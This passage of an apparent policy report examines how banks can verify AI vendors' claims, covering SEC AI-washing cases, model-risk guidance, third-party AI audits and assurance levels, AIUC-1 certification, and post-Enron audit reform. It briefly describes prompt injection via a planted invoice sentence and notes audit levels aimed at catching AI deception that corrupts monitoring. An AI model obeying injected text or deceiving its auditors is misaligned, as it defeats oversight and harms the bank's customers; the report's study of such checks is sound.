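|---|---|---|---|
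| Delphia | March 2024 | The investment adviser claimed AI capabilities it did not have | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | March 2024 | The investment adviser claimed AI-driven forecasts it did not have | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient | September 2024 | The former chief executive fabricated results for software that detects fake ad views | Guilty plea in a parallel criminal case; a year and a day in prison |
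| Presto Automation | January 2025 | The company hid the human work behind its AI for drive-through orders | Cease-and-desist order, no penalty |
| Nate | April 2025 | The founder claimed that AI completed purchases which contractors placed by hand | Founder pleaded not guilty; no trial by June 2026 |
| GenesisAI | August 2026 | The company and its founder negligently misstated revenue prospects, valuation and customer demand | Founder to pay a $50,000 penalty and $50,000 in disgorgement, plus interest |

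The fines alone would deter very little. With a 20% chance of exposure, Delphia's $225,000 penalty amounts to an expected loss of $45,000, which would not deter a firm that stood to gain more. Delphia's full loss was larger because it included legal fees and a public censure, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million, about fifty times what its founder agreed to pay. That comparison overstates the profit from the false statements, because some investors might have bought anyway. The SEC alleged negligence in that case, and the statements at issue concerned the business rather than the behaviour of an AI system.

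The Presto case illustrates the limit on L. The law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2025) reports that the SEC imposed no penalty because of the company's financial condition and the steps it had taken to correct the problem. A prison sentence like the one in the Kubient case doesn't depend on the company's finances, so personal liability can still deter executives at a vendor that is nearly out of money.

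Of the six claims, Presto's is also the closest to what a bank would want to know about its reviewer. The company reported that a very high share of orders were completed without human intervention. According to the SEC, the figure counted orders completed without help from restaurant staff, but workers in the Philippines and India processed the vast majority of the orders. A vendor could mislead a bank in the same way by reporting a "99% policy compliance" rate that leaves out every case it considers ambiguous.

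p is hard to estimate from cases like these because false claims that nobody exposes leave no record. Exposure can also be slow. A news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, the company collapsed about a year later, and the charges came in April 2025. SEC enforcement actions of all kinds fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), though the firm expects the agency's use of AI to make its investigations faster and better targeted. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that, according to the SEC's enforcement chief, staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. The chance of exposure may therefore be rising for AI claims even though the total number of enforcement actions is falling.

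Securities cases protect investors, however, so the SEC may never pursue a private vendor that misleads only its customers. A bank that relies on the vendor's declaration has the strongest reason to test it, and is often the only party with the records to do so.

### The bank's own validators

American banks were checking models long before language models arrived. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. The guidance is built around "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. These people need an incentive to find faults, the skill to find them and enough standing in the bank to make others act.

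For this reason, the two agencies wanted validation from people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the result. Developers and users could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. Validators would examine the model's design and the evidence behind it, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and validate every material change. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use or allow it only under tight constraints.

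The agencies also warned that a model's users seldom challenge results that benefit them, so their criticism is one-sided. If the payment reviewer escalates too many payments, customers complain about delays and the business line soon hears of it. But if it approves payments it should have escalated, no one complains until a supervisor or a criminal investigation finds one. Independent validators therefore have to search for wrongly approved payments, because complaints mainly reveal unnecessary escalations.

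A bank's validators also have limited independence, because they work for the company that saves money when the reviewer goes live, and a sceptical report may delay a project that senior managers want. The deterrence condition applies to the bank too, but the bank's L is often larger than the vendor's because a supervisor can penalise the bank and restrict its business.

### What replaced SR 11-7

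On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter lists SR 11-7 among the superseded documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that support anti-money-laundering compliance, which is part of the payment reviewer's job.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
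| Banks | No size threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Validators | Generally people with no role in development or use and no stake in the result | Experts with enough independence to stay objective |
| Timing | Checks before first use, then a review at least once a year | Generally before first use, then according to the model and its risks |
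| Urgent use before validation | Possible as a temporary exception, with time limits and limits on use | Possible for an urgent business need, with extra attention to limits and controls |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned; covers models with quantitative outputs | Outside the scope |

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* softens the language on independence, tying the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to the bank's organisational structure. The change is smaller than it looks, because the agencies had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and should be judged by actions and outcomes. For a system that can change every few weeks, the loss of the annual review probably matters more.

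The guidance excludes generative AI, but the regulators still expect a bank's general risk management to determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this as keeping generative AI under the expectations that apply to banks in general. An opinion piece in the trade newspaper American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the questions about AI agents themselves. In July, the consultancy CRA's note *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) said the regulators still planned to issue their request for information.

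A careful bank could keep using the 2011 method for its language models. The new text doesn't prevent this, and much of the 2011 method applies well, including the independent validators, the power to block a model and the validation of every material change.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) chose a broader definition of a model in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Like the American regulators in 2011, the PRA expects independent validation, and it asks each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Both American texts define a model by its quantitative estimates, whereas the British definition includes qualitative outputs. A system that sorts payments into "approve", "escalate" and "decline" and writes its reasons fits the British definition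 much better, and SS1/23 doesn't exclude generative AI. A British bank covered by SS1/23 therefore has a clearer starting point than an American one, although SS1/23 doesn't contain a test for language models either.

### What a bank can validate without the vendor's help

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to require evidence from vendors about a product's design and intended use, along with test results and a clear account of its limitations. Banks often get less, and the consultancy RiskSpan lists the usual obstacles: validators can't interview the developer or read the code, the documentation is inadequate, the development data is missing, and the effect of custom settings is unclear.

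For such cases, the regulators advised relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and both work on a language model. In sensitivity analysis, validators change an input slightly and watch the output, as the Santander researchers did when they reworded their case files. In benchmarking, they give the same cases to another vendor's model or to experienced staff and investigate the disagreements. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since vendors train them on much of the same text and they may share mistakes.

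The bank can also replay failed cases to separate the vendor's faults from its own. Payzun and colleagues suggest doing this with the document search switched off, with fixed background material, or with invented replies from the connected tools. If the reviewer still approves a payment barred by sanctions when given the correct customer file, the database did not cause the error.

Comparing outputs with real outcomes is much less useful for checking whether AI follows policy than it is for checking older models. When a credit model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower did. No later event reveals that policy required a payment to be escalated, because the payment may break the rule and still turn out to be harmless. Tracking how often staff override the AI is a partial substitute. In 2011 the regulators treated a high override rate as a sign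 that a model needs revision, but a low rate is reassuring only if staff are really checking the outputs.

The bank can't tell whether its test cases, or cases very like them, were in the model's training data. It can't repeat the tests behind the vendor's declaration without the vendor's materials, and it won't hear about failures at other banks unless someone tells it. The source code would help less than it does with a conventional credit model, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. Validators would learn more from the vendor's test records, incident reports and list of changes than from the code, and the vendor could share them more easily.

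Large banks can write these demands into a contract. A small bank has little leverage over a leading AI company and may have nobody on staff who can interpret the material. It can hire outside validators, but the 2011 guidance also called for someone inside the bank who could understand and evaluate their work. If the vendor withholds what the validators need, the bank can limit the system to low-value payments, have staff approve every decision, or buy from someone else.

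### When the vendor changes the model

The vendor may replace the model on its own schedule, so the bank needs a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of changes and keeps the old version running long enough for a retest. For important systems, Payzun and colleagues recommend first running the new version in "shadow mode", in which it handles real cases but staff don't act on its decisions, and then releasing it for a small share of the work.

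Without such a contract, the bank has to detect changes itself. It could run the same 200 stored cases every night and compare the decisions with earlier ones. If an update alters 2% of decisions at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 will change. If it alters only 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%. Language models can also give different answers to the same input without any update, so the bank first has to measure how much the decisions normally vary. The nightly check should catch a replaced model but could easily miss a small adjustment to a safety filter, and it doesn't show what changed.

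A bank that finds a change it objects to also needs an alternative. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable, and the same plan works for an update that fails validation. A bank can refuse the new version if it has already tested a second vendor's model or kept enough staff to review payments by hand. Without either, it will probably have to accept the update before testing it.

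## Third-party AI audits and the first markets for them

A bank that can't get enough evidence from its vendor, or has nobody who can interpret it, can pay an outside firm to examine the AI system. The firm gains less from a good result than the vendor or the bank does, although one of them usually pays its fee.

People disagree about how far removed from an AI system an auditor must be to count as a third party. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, include anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A bank's own validators could meet that definition, but not ISO's stricter one, because they work for the organisation that uses the system.

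### The steps of an AI audit

Suppose the bank hires an auditor to find out whether its case reviewer follows the payments policy. They first have to set the scope of the audit. Sensiba, an American accounting firm that audits AI agents, starts by defining the product, identifying the key people and reviewing the system's architecture. A client can use this stage to secure a good result. If the bank runs one reviewer for household payments and another, with looser instructions, for corporate payments, it can put only the first in scope. Readers then assume that a finding that is true of the audited system also holds for the others, a mistake that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "portfolio blindness". This can happen even if the client doesn't intend it. A published audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics covered a single product because the auditors had limited access, according to *A Chain Is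 Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*.

The auditor then turns the policy into criteria. A fixed threshold for escalating payments is easy to test, but it is harder to test a rule that the stated reasons must mention the facts that decided the case. The Santander experiment suggests that a language model may often break such a rule. A bank that picks the criteria will be tempted to leave rules like this out, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting auditors set the metrics themselves.

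In Kim and colleagues' method, an assessor looks beyond the system's outputs, interviewing everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people affected by the system and rating each stage of the work against a table of good practice. At the bank, the assessor might learn that the team handling escalations approves nearly everything late in the day, which testing the model would not show. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a housing-assistance tool at a government agency, and interviewed six experts about the method. The results are early evidence that assessors can use it to find problems. The researchers did not try to show that systems with better processes make better decisions.

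The access agreement comes next, and it may affect the result more than any later step. It sets which versions, logs and staff the auditor can reach, for how long, and who may publish the result. Outside assessors of the leading AI developers usually work under confidential contracts written for each job, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication. The bank could narrow access by offering a test copy of the reviewer instead of the live system. If the copy has last month's instructions or a stricter filter, the auditor certifies a different system from the one customers encounter. The auditor also has to run the tests where the client can't watch, because a client that sees the questions can adjust the system to answer them. If a client refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor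 count the refusal against the client, as financial auditors can.

The client can still influence the sample during the tests. A bank that selects 3,000 past decisions for the auditor can leave out the week when the customer database failed. If the auditor instead draws 3,000 at random from a full year's log, about 58 will come from that week.

The auditor then sorts the failures into findings, and the labels affect how serious the failures appear. If the AI approved ten payments that it should have sent to a senior employee, the auditor could report ten serious violations, one weakness in the process, or a remark about ambiguous wording in the policy. The auditor should therefore define the grades before testing, as with the pass mark.

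The vendor and the bank normally see a draft of the audit report and reply to it. This is fair, since an auditor can misread a policy and the vendor may know what caused a failure. But it also lets them bargain over the wording and fix faults before publication. A customer who reads "no open violations" can't tell whether the system passed every test or failed 40 and then received 40 patches. The auditor can make this clear by publishing the results from before and after the fixes, along with the reply.

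The final report often comes in two versions, a full one for the board and a summary for everyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts this as a way to protect secrets. But if the summary leaves out the audit's scope, the client can advertise the conclusion as if it covered the whole company.

The last step is the retest. If the auditor reruns only the 40 failed cases, the bank can easily make the retest worthless by adding 40 lines to the instructions to handle just those cases. The auditor needs a full set of new cases of the same kinds.

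### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors could complete all these steps and still justify very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates for companies that build the most advanced models, and the dates for the higher levels assume early investment.

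| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the auditor could miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the system through its interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some view of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
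| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

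At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts the company's statements. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. The auditor has a good chance of catching a company that is trying to deceive it only at AAL-3 and above.

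As of January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first examples was a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Most outside evaluators had less access and could only send inputs and read the outputs. Some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

The levels apply awkwardly to a bank, because the bank holds some of the evidence and the vendor holds the rest. The bank can give the auditor access to its logs, instructions and staff, which would allow something like AAL-2 for its own part of the system. The vendor may offer only the ordinary interface. This combined access may be enough to check a rule about escalating large payments, since the auditor can compare logged decisions with the policy. It gives much weaker support for a claim that the vendor will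 not change the model unannounced. An auditor could sensibly report one level for the bank's part and another for the vendor's.

### What published audits contain

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviews audits of whole AI systems and gives some idea of how far practice is from these proposals. Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that examined how a system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings. They compared these with aircraft certification, which relies on independent outside auditors, an agreed standard, and tests of the whole system for system-level faults.

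| Feature | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one | 65.5% |
| Use internal auditing | Nearly 75% |
| Use the word "auditor" | 44.8% |
| Discuss direct involvement of outside suppliers | 25.9% |
| Refer to an established standard or certification | Under 5% |
| Concern finance | 5.2% |

Under 5% of the 58 documents means two at most. The audits' methods also varied widely. The reviewers counted 33 qualities that the audits aimed to assess, with an average of seven per document. Just 6.9% of the documents looked at oversight, meaning who has the authority to accept or overrule the system. Some audits of "systems" measured only the model. One examined software for classifying skin cancer and reported figures such as sensitivity, the share of real cancers that the model detects, without testing how the software performed in a clinic.

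The sample is mostly academic, and the database searches ended in November 2024, so it provides little information about the commercial audits that firms have sold since. Many of the documents are also proposals, which have no outside auditor to report. Still, only three of the 58 documents dealt with finance, and a bank that wanted to copy an established method for auditing a payment reviewer would have found almost nothing in the sample.

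### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to create a market for AI audits by law. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

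The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit. The auditor can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or hold a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules don't prevent a vendor from choosing and paying the auditor, or from hiring the same firm again the next year, and they don't require auditors to have any professional qualifications.

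The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. But under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may be a sign of discrimination, so the employer would be publishing possible evidence against itself.

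For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. New York City's rules require an audit only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't easily check.

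A second study from 2024, *Auditing Work* by Groves and colleagues, looked at the auditors' side through interviews with 16 people who worked with the law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection acts mainly on complaints and had received only two. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, which failed to direct three-quarters of them to the right department.

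The audit requirement still stands, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year could cost an employer more than $500,000. But an employer that sees almost no chance of being caught has little reason to worry about the fines. Job applicants rarely know which tool rejected them, so complaints are a poor way to find violations.

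### AIUC-1 and the accountants

Companies also buy AI audits when no law requires them, usually because their customers want proof before signing a contract. To serve this market, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched a certification standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. Its more than 50 controls cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

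Certification requires quarterly adversarial testing and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributes to the standard. Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against the standard, says AIUC first helps the client correct gaps in its policies and technical controls. AIUC then tests the system for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe tool use, harmful outputs and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the system reads, such as the sentence "this payment is already approved" in an invoice. Finally, an auditor judges the evidence against the standard.

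Several firms sell parts of this work. Schellman says it only assesses clients and does not advise them. BSI, the British certification company, audits clients' governance, policies and operational controls. Sensiba is provisionally accredited as an auditor. AIUC has a greater conflict of interest because it helps clients prepare and then runs the technical tests. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has two co-authors who work at AIUC, calls for a strict boundary between those two kinds of work.

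Early certificates have gone to firms that work as auditors or sell to them. In May 2026, CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reported that Fieldguide, which makes AI software for audit and advisory firms, had received the certification. In August, KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain it, for an AI platform called aIQ Capture. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests.

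Nine hundred tests is a substantial effort, but their value depends on what they covered. If all of them had been independent cases from the platform's normal work, finding no violations would have put the violation rate below about 0.33% with 95% confidence. If they had been split evenly over six areas, the 150 tests in each would have put that area's rate only below about 2%. Adversarial tests may reveal more than these figures suggest. A bank could not use the results to judge whether an agent follows the bank's own escalation rules unless somebody had added those rules to the tests.

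The quarterly schedule improves on an annual audit. If a vendor changes its model at a random moment, the next test comes about six and a half weeks later on average, compared with 26 weeks for an annual one. Six and a half weeks is still a long time for a system that handles thousands of payments a day.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2.

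In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. The examination can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether systems process data properly, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Many business customers already require a SOC 2 report from their software suppliers.

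The two halves fit together reasonably well. For the vendor of the bank's model, the accountant would check whether somebody has to approve each software change and whether former employees lose their passwords. AIUC-1 adds tests of what the AI does. The accountants' half may soon change. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria ten days after the partnership became public, with comments open until 15 January 2027.

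### The insurer's interest

AIUC also offers insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani discusses the connection between testing and insurance in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*. The argument is that a tester that also insures the system loses money if its tests miss a fault, while an ordinary auditor might lose only a client.

Insuring the agents it certifies gives a certifier a financial reason to be strict only if it carries enough of the risk itself. Suppose a sound agent has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million claim in a year and a weak one has a 4% chance, so their expected claims are $50,000 and $200,000. An insurer that certifies the weak agent as sound, and charges the premium for a sound one, expects to lose an extra $150,000, which is more than a certification fee of, say, $100,000. But if other insurers at Lloyd's carry 90% of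 the risk, the certifier's share of the extra loss is only $15,000, and it gains by issuing the certificate. Customers should therefore ask how much of each claim AIUC itself would pay.

The other insurers also have a reason to watch the certifier, since they would bear the rest of any losses. But they may take years to notice a problem, because there is little history of claims from AI agents to compare with.

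Insurers also care only about failures that lead to claims. If the bank's reviewer approves a payment that should have been escalated under the bank's policy, and the payment turns out to be harmless, nobody files a claim, but a supervisor would still regard it as a violation. Insurance may also exclude regulatory fines, which are a large part of what a bank fears. Insurance therefore gives the certifier less reason to look for breaches that lead to no claim than for expensive accidents.

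### The Delve allegations

The value of the SOC 2 half depends on whether an accountant really did the work. In March 2026, anonymous former customers of Delve, a startup that sold software for passing compliance audits, accused it of faking audits. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which cooperative audit firms then approved without proper checks. According to the allegations described by Corporate Compliance Insights, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in a leaked spreadsheet were almost identical.

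Delve denied the accusations. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to the newsletter 1 Smart Business Story. It also said that it had never signed an audit report because independent auditors did that, according to Infinity Compliance. Templates plausibly explain part of the overlap, since the same criteria apply to every client. They would not explain the more serious allegation, that somebody wrote conclusions before the auditor had seen the evidence.

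Several customers said they were switching suppliers. Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. The AICPA's Peer Review Board, which oversees accountants' checks on one another's work, has issued guidance on the risks in SOC 2 engagements, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

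Delve's defence matters even if the allegations are false, because the software company gathers the evidence, the accountant signs the report, and each can blame the other when the report is wrong. The customer who relies on the report usually has no contract with the accountant and sees none of the underlying evidence. Delve reportedly promised to finish in days work that normally takes six to twelve months. A customer could have treated that speed as a warning, but few customers ask how long an audit took.

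Zeno.FM's summary of the AIUC interview says nobody can turn AIUC-1 into a formality, because a system either passes thousands of adversarial tests or fails them. Test results are harder to copy from one client to another than a description of a password policy. But somebody still chooses the tests and the pass mark, and a dishonest tester could invent the results. A second auditor would have to rerun a sample of the tests to detect invented results.

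### The British market

Britain has tried to grow the market without making audits compulsory. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies that sell AI assurance in the UK, with about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, or roughly £1.9 million per company. The roadmap estimates that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. In 2024 the government had estimated about £6.5 billion, so neither figure reliably predicts how many audits customers will buy.

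The total also overstates the number of independent auditors because it includes companies that sell testing tools or assess their own products. The government's 2024 survey found only 84 specialist assurance firms.

The department identifies a shortage of skills as one obstacle. An AI auditor may need to know machine learning, law and the client's industry, and no settled qualification covers all three. Another obstacle is access to information, because AI companies worry about security and trade secrets. The roadmap proposes two modest remedies. A group of experts and industry bodies would draft a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information auditors need, and an £11 million fund would support new assurance methods.

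The department also considered whether to certify individual auditors, their methods or the firms that employ them. It favours starting with individuals, through professional certification or registration. Certifying methods requires agreement on which ones work, and accrediting firms requires a standard to assess them against, but standards for AI assurance are still at an early stage.

Certifying auditors first is practical, because a professional body can teach ethics and basic testing before anyone agrees on the best test. It can also expel members who sign reports without reading the evidence. But a qualified auditor can accept a scope that leaves out the riskiest system, or a sample that the client picked. Certified methods would address these problems more directly, for example by requiring the auditor to draw the sample from the full log.

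## What financial auditing reform changed

Professional qualifications don't guarantee careful audits. American accountants already had exams, a code of ethics and settled methods in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed even though its auditor had approved its accounts for years. Congress rewrote the rules the next year. Researchers have since had more than two decades to study which changes made auditors more careful, but there is no comparable record for the AI assurance market.

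### Auditing before 2002

The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to publish accounts and have an independent auditor examine them, but nobody independent examined the auditors. Logothetis (2026), in *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB's Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives*, describes this as the structural problem that the failures of Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom exposed.

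The SEC could bring a case after a failure, but the profession ran the routine checks itself. Each large audit firm hired a rival to review its work every three years. Because the firms reviewed one another, none gained much from writing a harsh report. Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean review a few weeks after Enron went bankrupt.

A company's managers usually picked the auditor, agreed its fee and could replace it. They could also buy consulting from the same firm, so an auditor that objected to the accounts risked losing the consulting fees as well as the audit fee. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Those fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the Houston office's biggest client, so the partner in charge had far more to lose than the firm did.

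Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Accounting rules allowed this only if outsiders had put enough of their money at risk, and in some of the partnerships they had not. In February 2001, senior partners at Andersen, Enron's auditor, discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. In November Enron corrected its accounts, which cut its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients.

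### Six reforms

A vendor gains from a false declaration when the profit from the lie, G, exceeds the chance of exposure, p, times the resulting loss, L. The same condition applies to an auditor who signs doubtful accounts to keep a client. Most of the main reforms in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 change one of these three quantities.

| Reform | Requirement | Incentive it changes |
|---|---|---|
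| Public oversight | Auditors of listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects them and can fine or bar them | Raises p and L for a careless auditor |
| Limits on consulting | An auditor may not sell its audit clients bookkeeping, design of financial IT systems, internal auditing and several other services | Lowers G, because less income depends on a satisfied client |
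| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the client after five years | Raises p, because a successor soon reads the file |
| Audit committee | Directors who are independent of management hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Makes it harder for managers to dismiss an auditor who objects |
| Signed statements | The chief executive and finance chief sign each annual and quarterly report; a wilfully false signature can bring a $5 million fine and 20 years in prison | Raises L for the executives personally |
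| Audits of internal controls | Management assesses its controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion | Raises the chance that someone finds a weak control before it leads to false accounts |

The evidence for the consulting ban is mixed. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used unpublished fee data from before the Act to compare companies that later corrected their accounts with similar companies that did not. It found no clear link between corrections and buying financial IT systems or internal auditing from the auditor, two of the services that Congress banned. It did find a link with a loosely defined category of other services. The ban may still increase investors' trust in audits, but these results give little reason to think it prevented many errors.

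Partner rotation has better support. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied Chinese records of the corrections auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. Partners apparently work more carefully when they know a colleague will soon take over, and successors catch problems their predecessors missed or tolerated.

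Investors seem to have learned little from the signed statements. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of hundreds of large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no noticeable reaction in share prices, whether or not executives signed on time. Executives may still have checked their accounts more carefully before signing, which a study of share prices could not detect.

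The audits of internal controls produced the clearest trade-off. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) compared companies with slightly more than $75 million in publicly traded shares, which had to comply, with companies slightly below that line, which did not. Compliance made reported earnings more cautious, but it roughly doubled audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Congress later permanently exempted smaller companies from the requirement to get an auditor's opinion on their controls.

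The effect of audit committees is harder to isolate because the stock exchanges imposed the rule on nearly all listed companies at about the same time. The reform left companies paying for their own audits, although experiments in other settings suggest that who pays affects what auditors report.

### What inspections changed

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors select an audit, read the auditor's working papers, question the team, and judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the opinion, but they don't redo the audit. The board then publishes a report on the firm. It keeps criticisms of the firm's own quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, which gives the firm a strong reason to fix them.

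The PCAOB has more than 500 inspectors, who examine 220 to 230 firms a year in over 30 jurisdictions, according to a board member's statement on the 2026 budget. Brokers and audited companies fund the board through a compulsory levy, so it doesn't depend on the audit firms for money.

Some auditors left the market instead of facing inspection. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left tended to be weaker, and the auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive.

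The effect of inspections is difficult to measure within the US because all the auditors of listed companies came under the PCAOB at the same time. Foreign auditors provide a better comparison. The board is supposed to inspect every auditor of an SEC-registered company, wherever the auditor is, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors in those countries went uninspected but worked under the same American rules as the auditors the board did inspect.

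Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors open to PCAOB inspection with auditors who were not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The groups had not differed observably before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries that allowed inspection had better auditors all along. The effect also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator, so a second inspector seems to have helped.

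None of these measures is a direct count of false accounts. Auditors could issue more warnings out of timidity, but that would not so easily explain the fall in earnings manipulation, and the three measures together are fairly persuasive. A government that blocks foreign inspectors may also differ from others in ways that only matter later, and this comparison can't fully rule that out.

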